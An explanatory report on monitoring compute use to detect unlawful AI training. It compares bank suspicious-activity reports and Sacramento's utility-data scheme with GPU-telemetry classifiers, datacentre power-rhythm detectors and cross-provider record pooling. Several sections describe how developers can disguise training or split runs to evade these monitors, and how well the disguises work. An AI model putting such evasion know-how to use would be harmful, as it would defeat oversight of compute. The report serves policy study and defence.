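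In two-thirds of the tax investigators' new cases, the main subject had a cash report on file, but only about 1 per cent of cases began with one. A report that shows only that a customer crossed a threshold gives an investigator little reason to open a case. It may still be useful later, when the investigator needs to know where a suspect keeps money. Investigators would probably use reports of large compute rentals in much the same way.

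The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) also finds many of its suspects in the database. The share of its active investigations with a link to a suspicious activity or cash report ranged from 15 per cent in international terrorism to 48 per cent in organised drug crime. The bureau arrested 5,957 people "tied to" such reports in fiscal 2025, though the report could be anything from the tip that started a case to a record of a routine cash deposit. Across the five FBI programmes that FinCEN lists, about 20,000 suspicious activity reports, or 0.4 per cent of the year's total, named a person under investigation. This understates the share of reports that are useful, because 464 agencies can search the database and a report may first become useful years after a bank files it.

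In a survey of about 1,400 investigators who use the database, 90 per cent said it had helped them identify new leads. FinCEN warns that the response rate was low and that it did not check whether satisfied users were more likely to reply.

Banks have a less favourable impression. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, surveyed 19 of them about 2017 and found that investigators followed up a median of 4 per cent of their suspicious activity reports. This figure may understate how much the reports are used, because the institute's members want to file fewer of them and investigators can read a report without contacting the bank. Still, for most reports the bank never learns whether its suspicion was right, so it has little feedback to help it decide whether to file the next one.

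### Why banks report too much

A bank may face an enormous fine for failing to report a money launderer. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in cases against TD Bank, the cash carrier Brink's and a Californian card club. Reporting an innocent customer carries almost no risk, because the law protects the bank from being sued over the report and the customer will probably never find out. Employees who are unsure will therefore usually file a report, which the industry calls defensive filing.

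It is hard to say how common needless reporting is. The number of reports has risen every year since 2022, but fraud may have risen too, and nobody checks afterwards whether each report was right. The incentive to over-report is clear, though, and cloud providers would have had it too under the 2024 proposal, which penalised missing reports but not needless ones. Cloud providers would have had one reason for restraint that US banks mostly lack, the risk of losing foreign customers to providers outside the scheme.

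Filing is also expensive, because people have to examine the alerts that software produces. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on 11 banks. Compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act took about 2 per cent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1 per cent at each of the three largest. Reporting would probably also take a larger share of expenses at smaller cloud providers. According to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*, FinCEN claims $10 billion in savings from recent deregulation, but that figure covers its deregulatory work in general and is little guide to the cost of suspicious activity reports.

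### Sacramento's lists of high electricity users

Indoor cannabis farms need strong lamps, and the lamps use a lot of electricity. In about 2014 a Sacramento police captain, worried about violence and fire hazards at illegal farms, arranged for the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a publicly owned supplier, to help find them. The City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025) describes how the arrangement worked from July 2023:

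1. About every three months, a civilian employee of the police sent SMUD a request for each of several zip codes. It asked for every residential customer who had used at least 2,800 kilowatt-hours in the previous month.
2. SMUD returned names, addresses and monthly totals. The police removed homes outside the city and sent the list back.
3. SMUD checked which of the remaining homes used power in a 12-hour or 18-hour cycle. Growers typically light young plants for 18 hours a day and mature ones for 12.
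4. Police generally sent a warning letter to homes below 8,000 kilowatt-hours and gave the occupants 30 days to correct any violation. They investigated heavier users directly, as well as people they had dealt with before.
5. If officers found enough other evidence, they applied for a search warrant.

The cycle check made the list more accurate than a threshold alone would have. Eight H100 chips running day and night would use about 4,000 kilowatt-hours a month, not counting the rest of the server. That would exceed the limit, but their steady load should not resemble the on-off pattern of a lamp on a timer.

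The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represented residents in a lawsuit against the scheme, says that SMUD searched the records of all 650,000 of its customers and passed on more than 33,000 tips in a decade. The number of homes reported is probably smaller, because the same home may have appeared on several lists.

#### The falling threshold

EFF reports that the threshold was 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 and 2,800 in 2023. The city agrees that police changed it several times, most recently in 2022, and says they did so because growers had bought more efficient equipment to avoid detection. Lowering the threshold also meant that more ordinary homes exceeded it. One SMUD analyst admitted using 3,500 kilowatt-hours in the previous month.

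Something similar could happen with compute. As training becomes more efficient, a regulator who wants to keep finding equally capable models has to lower the reporting threshold, and each reduction means reports on more customers doing ordinary work.

#### How often the lists were wrong

The city's expert found that nearly 97 per cent of investigations into illegal cannabis farms began with SMUD's data. This shows how heavily the police relied on SMUD's lists, but not how accurate the lists were. If officers hardly look for farms in any other way, almost all investigations will start from the lists, even if most of the listed homes contain no farm. Measuring accuracy requires the share of listed homes that contained a farm, which neither side's main figures include.

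Some customers were certainly innocent. Petitioners' examples of other causes of high electricity use included electric heating, a heated swimming pool, Christmas lights, cryptocurrency mining and a house with three kitchen islands. The magazine Reason reported that police often found fish tanks and medical devices.

Alfonso Nguyen, who lives in Sacramento County, uses a lot of electricity because of a spinal injury. He charges an electric wheelchair at home and runs heating or air conditioning almost constantly because his body cannot regulate its temperature well. Nguyen (2025), in *Declaration of Alfonso Nguyen in Support of Petition for Writ of Mandate*, stated under penalty of perjury that two sheriff's deputies came to his gate in May 2020, accused him of growing cannabis, and told him that the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) had reported his high electricity use. When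 he refused to let them in without a warrant, he says, one deputy put a hand over his holstered gun. He also says that deputies had pushed their way in a few years earlier, searched the house and found nothing.

On this account, the meter correctly showed that Nguyen used a lot of electricity, but the deputies drew the wrong conclusion from it. A phone call might have helped him, but more precise metering would not have. Investigators can make the same mistake with an accurate cloud bill.

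EFF also alleged that the scheme targeted Asian residents. It quoted an analyst who considered a home suspicious because it was "4k [kWh], Asian", and said that police had sent warning letters in English and Chinese but in no other language. SMUD's *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025) denied that the utility had edited lists to leave only Asian-sounding names, and maintained that the petitioners had largely abandoned the claim of discrimination. The court ruled only on privacy and search claims, so its judgment does not settle whether the scheme discriminated. If the quotation is accurate, at least one analyst used ethnicity to judge whether high consumption was suspicious. A cloud provider's employee might similarly use a customer's nationality to guess the purpose of a large rental.

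### Why the court stopped the scheme

A California statute bars publicly owned utilities from disclosing customers' electricity data except in limited circumstances. The Sacramento Municipal Utility District relied on an exception for an "ongoing investigation" and argued that state law required it to answer police requests.

On 20 November 2025 the Sacramento County Superior Court rejected this defence. Police had regularly asked for data on whole zip codes without a report or other evidence of a crime there. SMUD knew that they had only a general interest in enforcing the cannabis laws. It had drafted the request form, which included a preprinted statement that an investigation was under way. The judge wrote that the utility and the city had "developed a relationship beyond that of utility provider and law enforcement."

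The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), signed on 8 January, orders SMUD to stop giving police customer lists by zip code unless there is an ongoing investigation. It does not forbid SMUD to answer a request about a particular suspect. The court dismissed the claims against the city and its police chief, and the claim that the scheme breached the state constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. It held that only SMUD, which supplied the data, had broken the law. A cloud provider that gave police a similar list might also be liable, even if the police were free to ask for it.

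The ruling comes from a trial court and does not bind other courts. It also depends on a statute about electricity data, so a computing provider could not assume that a court would treat it like an electricity supplier.

#### What the data revealed

The city had argued that a monthly total reveals nothing intimate about a household, because high consumption can come from a swimming pool, a kiln or a greenhouse. This is a reasonable argument about privacy, but it undermines the case for the lists, because a total with so many innocent explanations is also poor evidence of a cannabis farm.

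The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) improved the evidence by analysing hourly readings, which can show when people sleep or leave the house. It told police only that a home had a 12-hour or 18-hour cycle of electricity use. The city saw this as protecting customers, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected that the utility was still searching the detailed data at the request of police, even if police never received it. The same dispute would arise if a cloud provider told an agency only which customers appeared to be training a model, because the provider would have searched every customer's telemetry to identify them.

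#### The cost of challenging the scheme

The scheme had run for about eight years when residents sued in September 2022, and the court ruled three years later. The police made their last request in November 2024, a year before the ruling would have required them to stop. According to EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026), the residents' lawyers went through nearly 100,000 pages of documents and had to subpoena other local governments, partly because SMUD had kept few of its communications with police. They asked for about $2.1 million in fees, including a 50 per cent enhancement.

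Nguyen could sue because deputies had told him that their information came from SMUD, which at first denied providing it. A customer who is on a list but never visited has no way of knowing that they are on it. Bank customers don't know when they are reported either, because the law deliberately keeps the reports secret from them. Cloud customers would also be unable to correct a mistaken report unless the rules required someone to tell them about it.

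### Where computing differs

The clearest difference is the number of customers. The Commerce Department expected only about 500 reports of AI training a year. It allowed 20 hours of staff time for each, and at that rate the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports would occupy about 48,000 full-time staff. An agency that receives 500 reports can read all of them and telephone the customers, even if nearly all the customers turn out to be innocent. This advantage depends on a high threshold, and there is no public count of how many customers rent enough chips to cross one. If a regulator lowered the threshold as far as Sacramento's police did theirs, the workload would grow quickly.

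Large compute customers are also mostly companies. A wrongly suspected company is likely to receive a letter, which its lawyers can answer with contracts and project records. That is far less frightening than armed deputies at the gate of a disabled man's home. However, the company may have to reveal trade secrets, and its provider might drop it to avoid trouble, as banks sometimes do with their customers. Universities and small research groups would find it harder to defend themselves than a large developer would.

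Suspicions of unlawful AI development are harder to check, however. An officer with a warrant can enter a building and see whether cannabis is growing there, but can't tell by looking at a row of servers whether they are being used unlawfully. Where the offence depends on who owns the customer, as it does under the 2026 export rule, investigators can at least use the methods that banks already use to trace owners.

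Banks also have better descriptions of what to look for. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN published 12 alerts, notices and analyses on subjects such as Iranian oil smuggling and Chinese money-laundering networks. These draw on past reports and tell banks which patterns deserve attention. An agency writing such guidance on unlawful AI training would have hardly any solved cases to draw on. Providers would have to start by guessing, and would improve only if the agency told them which of their reports had been right.

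### Asking about a named suspect

Banks take part in another scheme that avoids many of the problems that arose in Sacramento. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, an investigator with credible evidence against a person can ask FinCEN to send the name to thousands of financial institutions. Each institution then checks whether it holds an account or has handled a transaction for that person. In fiscal 2025 investigators made 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and companies and received 64,259 positive answers, an average of about nine for each name.

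The government asks banks only about people it already suspects, so a bank has no reason to report customers merely to protect itself, and the government learns nothing about people whom nobody suspects. Cloud providers could answer similar requests from their customer files without estimating compute or inspecting anyone's work. An agency that already suspected a developer, perhaps because of a tip from an employee or a chip supplier, could find out within days where the developer rented machines. The method would fail against a developer that nobody suspected, or one that rented through a front company whose name the agency did not know.

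## Experiments that detect AI training from chip readings and power use

To find a developer whom nobody suspects, a cloud provider or an agency has to recognise AI training without reading the customer's code or data, and bills alone don't show it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to recognise training from readings that AI chips report, such as their power draw and temperature. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for it in the electricity use of a whole data centre. Both methods did well in tests, but neither group has tried its method on a data centre's real customers. Even a correct detection would show only that someone is training a model, which is usually legal.

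### Earlier searches for hidden cryptocurrency mining

Security researchers had already worked on the similar problem of people secretly mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines. Miners repeat one kind of calculation to earn digital coins. In one case, hackers hijacked Tesla's Amazon cloud account to mine.

Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, looked for mining in a processor's performance counters, which record events such as the number of instructions executed. They fitted statistical classifiers to examples of mining and other work. They expected that miners could escape detection only by earning less. *CloudShield* (2021), on detecting attacks in the cloud, points out that classifiers that need examples of attacks can miss any attack that differs from them. Both points also apply to AI training.

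A cloud provider that finds AI training on its chips can't conclude from this alone that something is wrong, because customers rent AI chips for that purpose. Cryptocurrency mining is easier to judge, since a company that finds it on its servers usually runs no miners of its own and knows at once that something is wrong.

### Why training leaves a physical trace

Each step of a training run has three parts. The forward pass calculates the model's output and its error, the backward pass calculates how much each weight contributed to that error, and the optimiser update changes the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass.

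The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much arithmetic as running a finished model on it. Rahman and Tajdari estimate that training also uses about three times as much energy. A developer can shift this energy use to other times but can't avoid it, because the model would not improve without the backward pass.

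The argument is sound, but a provider doesn't know how much text a customer's chips have processed. A chip that runs a finished model on three times as much text may consume as much energy as a chip in training. Rahman and Tajdari ran into this difficulty when they tried 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and measured how much arithmetic the chip did for each unit of data it moved to and from memory. In 101 of them, the result fell within the range typical of training. A detector therefore can't rely on averages and has to use changes in the readings over time.

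Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded these changes by clamping a probe around the power cables of an H200, another Nvidia data-centre chip, and sampling the current ten million times a second. The optimiser update stood out most clearly. Power dips briefly during the update, probably because the chip spends much of that time waiting for memory. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier told training, inference and other work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models that were not among its examples.

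### A classifier for chip readings

Rahman and Tajdari used the monitoring software built into Nvidia's chips to record nine readings once a second: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates at which data enters and leaves. Collecting these readings doesn't noticeably slow the customer's work. Another method, which uses detailed performance counters, adds between 1,200 and 5,300 per cent to a program's running time, which no paying customer would accept.

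Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop graphics card to Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip. They trained a model in 867 runs and disguised the training in 421 of those. Another 352 runs used already trained models, mostly language models. The other 185 covered scientific simulation, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and similar work, as well as idle chips.

The researchers divided each recording into 30-second windows and described each window with 166 numbers, including the average power, the spread of the memory readings and the strength of any repeating pattern. They then classified the windows with a random forest, a type of machine-learning model.

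A random forest consists of many decision trees, in this case 400. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers, such as whether the power varied by more than a certain amount. The software builds each tree from a different random sample of the labelled examples, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. Together, the trees estimate the probability that the chip is training a model, and the user decides how high that probability must be to count as a detection.

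Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups, fitted the forest to four of them and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every group. The forest classified 98.2 per cent of the windows correctly. It identified 98.9 per cent of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of the other windows as training (its false-positive rate). It was almost as accurate with windows of only five seconds.

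These figures come from 1,396 runs, but only 983 runs in the whole collection were undisguised. The test must have included disguised training, although the paper introduces it as a test without disguises. The forest's examples probably included other runs with the same disguises.

A provider would not need a new classifier for each chip model. Rahman and Tajdari trained the forest on examples from eight of nine chip models and tested it on the ninth. Whichever model they left out, accuracy on undisguised work was at least 99 per cent. The forest did much worse when trained on examples from a single consumer chip and tested on data-centre chips.

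It is less clear how well these results apply to large training runs, because the largest machine tested had eight chips and a frontier run uses thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to be easier to recognise, because the constant traffic between chips leaves further traces. Their results on eight chips support this, since the forest recognised at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training on several chips. The collection lacked some common data-centre work, such as serving a model to many users at once and processing large databases, and the false-positive rate on that work could be higher or lower than 3 per cent. The tests also covered no chips made by Google, Amazon or Huawei.

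#### Disguised training

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new disguises, measured how well they worked, and refitted the classifier with the new examples. They ended with 20 families of disguise. When they withheld one family at a time from the examples, the classifier still recognised an average of 92.2 per cent of the withheld family.

The disguises that were hardest to detect came in the last round, when the evader could study the inner workings of the previous classifier. Accuracy on them was between 43 and 87 per cent before the classifier had examples of them and 100 per cent afterwards. The 100 per cent figure is only limited reassurance for a provider, because the provider would get such examples only by catching someone using the disguise or by inventing the same one first.

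Rahman and Tajdari call the last round a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. They have released their own classifier for others to test, so a developer could get that one without stealing it. A provider would do better to train its own version and keep it secret.

Disguising training also slows it down. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises with their external probe, and these reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. For each disguise, they tested a classifier that had examples of the other three. It recognised at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, and 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding a rule aimed at the optimiser update raised recognition under the fourth to at least 98 per cent.

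### How many flags would be right

The share of a provider's flags that are correct depends on how rare covert training is. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 jobs are covert training and the rest are not training. With a recall of 98.9 per cent, the classifier finds about 99 of the 100. It also wrongly flags 3.06 per cent of the other 99,900 jobs, or about 3,057. Only about 3 per cent of the 3,156 flags are therefore correct.

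In Rahman and Tajdari's own test, 97.4 per cent of the flags were correct. More than half of the runs in that test were training, compared with one job in a thousand in the example, which uses the same classifier and error rates.

The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Covert runs flagged | Other jobs flagged | Share of flags that are covert runs |
|---|---|---|---|
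| 100 covert runs among 100,000 jobs | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |
| The same, with the disguise that was hardest to detect (43% recall) | 43 | 3,057 | 1.4% |
| The provider checks only the 1,000 largest jobs, which include all the covert runs | 99 | 28 | 78% |
| 10,000 of the 100,000 jobs are lawful training | 99 | 12,641 | 0.8% |

Checking only the largest jobs helps most, and the provider can identify them from its bills. If each flag took 20 hours to investigate, as the US Commerce Department assumed for its 2024 reports, the 3,156 flags in the first row would occupy about 32 people for a year, and the 127 flags in the third row would occupy one person for a little more than a year. These estimates assume that the error rates found on machines with up to eight chips also hold for very large jobs.

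The example treats each job as a single decision, but the published rates apply to 30-second windows, and an hour-long job contains 120 of them. If errors in different windows were independent, and the provider flagged a job whenever any window looked like training, it would flag about 98 per cent of innocent hour-long jobs. It could avoid this by flagging a job only if most of its windows looked like training. But errors within one job are unlikely to be independent, because an unusual program that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next. A longer recording doesn't help in that case.

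The provider could also demand a higher probability before it flags a job. For half of the flags in the first row to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent, a thirtieth of the published rate, with no loss of recall. But a stricter setting also misses more training. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a cloud provider would probably choose a strict setting to avoid bothering customers, while a regulator might accept more false alarms to catch every run.

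### The rhythm in a data centre's power use

Power use in large training runs rises and falls in a cycle of about a second, much shorter than the daily cycle of cannabis growers' lamps that Sacramento's electricity supplier looked for. The chips calculate together, then pause together to exchange their corrections to the model, and use much less power during the pause. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a steadier power supply for AI servers, puts the drop at 80 per cent for an H100. The power use of a job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts.

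When thousands of machines do unrelated work, the swings in their power use largely cancel out. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that these swings add up in a training run because every chip has to wait at the same point. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes large power swings across a whole data centre when a single training job uses most of its chips.

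Grid engineers study these swings because they can travel a long way. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) describes a 2019 case in which a faulty steam turbine in Florida caused power swings that reached New England and lasted 18 minutes. The paper estimates that AI training causes swings of tens of megawatts at a single data centre, at 0.2 to 3 cycles a second.

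#### Following a rhythm that drifts

An inspector can easily find a perfectly steady rhythm by calculating the strength of the power signal at each frequency and looking for a peak. Real training runs are less regular, because an overheated chip or a congested network can change the pace for seconds to hours, which spreads the peak over many frequencies. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a standard test for a fixed frequency found 98 per cent of runs whose pace did not drift, but only 23 per cent when the pace typically drifted by 0.4 cycles a second.

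They therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators and astronomers use to follow faint signals of changing frequency:

1. An inspector records the site's power for five minutes and divides the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame, a computer calculates the strength of the signal at 23 frequencies between about 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
3. It divides each strength by the middle value for that frame and takes the natural logarithm. A frequency 2.7 times as strong as the middle value gets 1 point, and one 7.4 times as strong gets 2.
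4. It looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. Every move to a neighbouring frequency costs 1 point.

The score of the recording is

score = (points along the best path − number of moves) ÷ 36.

If a strong rhythm drifts in frequency, a path gains more points by following it than it loses by moving. In random noise, the strongest frequency jumps from frame to frame, so a path that followed it would lose most of its points by moving. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best of about 10^49 possible paths without trying them all. In one simulated recording of inference, the best path scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

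#### From five minutes to a day

Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold to give false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings. They detected every undisguised training run when the drift was 0.4 cycles a second or less. The detection rate was lowest, at 96 per cent, for the largest drift they tried.

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is still too high for continuous monitoring, because a day has 288 five-minute periods and an innocent data centre would set off about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from many recordings. They compared each recording's score with those of 5,000 simulated recordings of sites without a large training run and calculated p, roughly the share of simulated recordings that scored at least as high. They then converted each p into a factor of 1 ÷ (2√p) and multiplied the factors together as the day went on.

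An innocent recording contributes a factor of 1 on average, so the product seldom becomes large. A recording with a p of 0.01 contributes a factor of 5, and five such recordings in a row bring the product to 3,125, above the alarm level of 1,000. In theory, at most one innocent site in 1,000 would ever reach that level, however long the monitoring lasted. This guarantee holds only if the simulated recordings resemble the real site and one false alarm doesn't make another more likely. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the method raised three false alarms.

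Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight kinds of disguise. Only one hid more than a quarter of the recordings. In its most effective form, it hid 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings, but the combined test still caught 44 per cent of these runs within an hour and 87 per cent within a day. Most of the remaining 13 per cent would have escaped however long the monitoring continued, because the evidence against them did not build up.

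This disguise keeps the chips running at full speed but makes training less efficient. In experiments with a small language model, the most effective form needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same error, and another form needed 267 per cent more. If the lower figure held for large models, the earlier example of renting 10,000 H100s for a month would cost about $28 million instead of $14 million. The run would grow to about 1.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, above the EU's threshold. The disguise would therefore make the developer more conspicuous in billing records. The small model had only 30 million adjustable numbers, so it is uncertain whether a frontier model would need as large an increase in compute.

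#### Simulated data and similar loads

Kimpson and colleagues simulated all the power recordings in this work. For training runs, they adapted a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which draws on published measurements. The model assumes that power falls by about 30 per cent during each pause, much less than the 80 per cent measured on an H100, so the rhythm of a real run may be easier to find than the simulated one.

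Kimpson and colleagues' simulation of inference has much less support. They wrote it themselves, following published accounts of how AI services schedule work, and have not compared it with measurements. The false-alarm rate depends heavily on this simulation, because inference is the innocent activity that the method must distinguish from training. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) notes that requests often arrive in bursts, which make a chip's power jump between idle and nearly full. Regular bursts might look like training, though irregular ones should not matter much.

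Kimpson and colleagues tested this with three more elaborate classifiers and five simulated loads that produced no trained model. The loads included a repetitive program unrelated to AI, a power controller that switched up and down, and inference requests at regular intervals. Each classifier labelled at least 97 per cent of each load's recordings as training. A better classifier would not solve this problem, because the meter measures only power, so activities with the same power pattern produce the same recording.

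Equipment in real data centres also produces its own power oscillations. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes one that lasted two hours, which the utility Dominion observed in an area with many data centres. The owner of one site traced it to backup power units. At more than 14 cycles a second, it was far too fast for this method to mistake it for training, but a slower fault might be mistaken for it. According to the same review, researchers can't confirm the power signatures of real sites without data that operators keep private.

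The signal may also weaken for reasons unrelated to concealment. Southern Company, a US utility, now limits the size of swings in a data centre's power use at 0.1 to 5 cycles a second, a range that includes the rhythm of training. Data centres can comply by smoothing their load. At the 100-megawatt cluster, smoothing software removed the training pulses completely. If a site smooths its load with batteries, an inspector could place the meter between the batteries and the chips, but would need access to the building.

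The method does not measure the size of a training run either. Total electricity use gives only a loose limit on how much an uncooperative operator has computed, so an inspector who detected a training rhythm would still not know whether the run exceeded a legal threshold.

### When training is unlawful

In the last row of the table, 10,000 of the 100,000 jobs are lawful training. Even a perfect classifier would flag 10,100 jobs, of which only 1 per cent would be unlawful. To find those 100, an investigator would need a list of authorised runs with the developer, location, dates and approximate size of each. The investigator could then set aside every detection that matched an entry and ask about the others.

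Agencies have no list of most training runs, because developers don't need permission for them. The EU's notifications cover only the largest models, and New York will register developers rather than training runs. An agency could build a fuller list only if the law required developers to declare their runs.

A training detector would be of little use in enforcing the US export rule of November 2026, which covers inference as well as training. The rule depends on who owns the customer, which power and temperature readings cannot establish. The detectors would be most useful under a law that restricted training but allowed inference, as some proposed international agreements would.

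Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method in which the operator declares what work a chip will do and an inspector records the chip's current during that work. Afterwards, a monitor raises an alarm whenever the current differs from the recordings. The method needs no examples of training, so it avoids the weakness of the earlier classifiers. In a test on one H200, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

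An alarm from this monitor means that the chip is doing undeclared work, which may or may not be AI training. The alarm was on almost all the time when the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares the alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which obliges inspectors to ask questions but does not prove a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to change its plans.

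One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for one chip, but at that rate 10,000 chips, each with its own probe, would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, though alarms on chips doing the same job might often coincide. The rate for one chip is also uncertain, because the test included less than half an hour of declared inference and the chip was idle for the rest.

The method also depends on good recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor's alarm stayed on for nearly all of the chip's idle time, which made the mistake obvious. Another faulty set of recordings caused the monitor to miss all 188 episodes, with no alarms on declared work to reveal the mistake. Kimpson therefore recommends testing the monitor with work that the inspector knows is training.

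These requirements suit a site that runs one or two models predictably. They would be hard to meet in a public cloud, where customers start new programs all the time and nobody could record each one in advance.

### Who could use each method

A cloud provider is in the best position to use chip readings. Its customers control their own programs but not the machines or the system software, so they can't easily falsify the readings. A provider can also compare a detection with the customer's bill and ask the customer what the job is. If a run is spread over several companies, however, each provider has readings for only its own part.

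A developer with its own data centre controls the software that reports the readings and could send an outside inspector false ones. Rahman and Tajdari say that to prevent this, an inspector would need chips that protect the readings from tampering, a digital signature on everything the chips send, and proof that nobody has altered the monitoring software. They leave open whether anyone can build such chips. An external probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's avoids the problem, but someone has to install it on the hardware, and the regulator would probably have to keep staff at the site.

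The chip readings contain none of the code, data or weights that confidential computing protects. Collecting them is much less intrusive than searching a customer's files, but it would still be a search of every customer, as in Sacramento. Faster measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's weights or the text its users typed. An agency that only wants to detect training therefore has a reason to take one reading a second rather than ten million.

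The power method would suit an electricity supplier or an inspector with a meter at the site. It would be most valuable for monitoring developers that own their data centres and so have no cloud bills. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. The Sacramento supplier took readings hourly, which is 7,200 times less often. Some utilities may already have suitable equipment at large data centres, since Southern Company could not enforce its limit on rapid power swings without fast measurements.

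At a data centre with several tenants, the agency would have to report the supplier's alarm to the cloud provider, which could use its chip readings to find the customer responsible.

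## Pooling records when a training run is spread over several cloud providers

A developer can split a training run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees the whole run and each part stays below the legal thresholds. This is called structuring, as in banking. To detect the run, someone has to combine the providers' records.

A provider can easily compare records across its own accounts. Egan and Heim think providers probably already check whether one customer is posing as several, because such customers also get around the terms of service. Comparing records across competing companies is much harder.

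### Adding up one customer's jobs

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a method for finding such runs. It rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can host a frontier training run.
- Each provider can record a job's chips, hours, bandwidth between machines, and data traffic in and out.
- Providers verify their customers' identities.
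- They report large jobs to each other or to a central body, under a customer number instead of a name.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

Under the last assumption, Seferis and Fist count their limits as successful if they stretch a hidden run to three years or more, because the rest of the field will have advanced by then. They don't expect to make a hidden run impossible.

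In the first stage, each provider sorts its own jobs. If the customer declares that a job is training, the provider accepts this. Otherwise, it compares the job's total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between machines with fixed limits. A job above all three limits counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as "potentially training". The limit on total operations has to be far below the legal threshold, because each provider may host only part of a run. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

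The second stage combines the flagged jobs of one customer:

1. A computer gathers the jobs from every account and provider and examines every period between the first start and the last finish.
2. It adds up the operations of jobs that ran one after another.
3. It adds up jobs that ran at the same time, if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
4. It adds up combinations of the two.
5. If any total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed exceeds a limit, it marks the customer for inspection.

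Suppose three providers each report a job of 4 × 10^24 FLOP under the same customer number, one after another. No single job reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but together they come to 1.2 × 10^25, so an inspector would look at the customer.

The limit on speed could produce a long list. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a developer who stayed below it would need three to four years to train a frontier model. If a regulator based the limit on 10^25 FLOP in three years, it would be about 10^17 operations a second, which 106 H100s reach at full speed. At $2 per chip-hour, anyone spending about $1.9 million a year on such chips could face an inspection, whatever the chips were doing. Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training. However, many more can afford 106 chips. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the limit would be ten times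 higher and the list much shorter.

### How well the method would work

Seferis and Fist did not test the method on real or simulated records, so its error rate is unknown. They argue that a customer can add activity to disguise a job but can't remove the computation that training needs, so a large job stays above the limits. They also argue that dividing a run into consecutive jobs changes neither its total computation nor its speed. If the parts run at the same time, they argue, the parts have to exchange corrections to the model, and the volume of data reveals them.

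The argument about consecutive jobs rests almost entirely on arithmetic. The argument about simultaneous jobs is weaker, and Seferis and Fist concede that it fails if the parts of a run can train while exchanging almost no data. They thought this unlikely for frontier models, partly because the experiments they cite, from 2023 and 2024, used models with at most a billion parameters. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, reports that developers have since trained Covenant-72B, which has 72.7 billion parameters, over the internet. Seferis and Fist also expect the exchanges to form a regular pattern, but Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, think a developer could probably mask it.

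The method fails if the customer number is wrong. It adds up the jobs of one customer, so it would miss a training run if each part belonged to a different front company. Egan and Heim suggest that a government team investigate buyers itself and make spot checks, which is realistic while few companies buy this much compute. Data traffic might also help, since large transfers between the jobs of two supposedly unrelated customers give an investigator a reason to ask why. Kryś and colleagues think this kind of detection is possible, but difficult unless providers share information.

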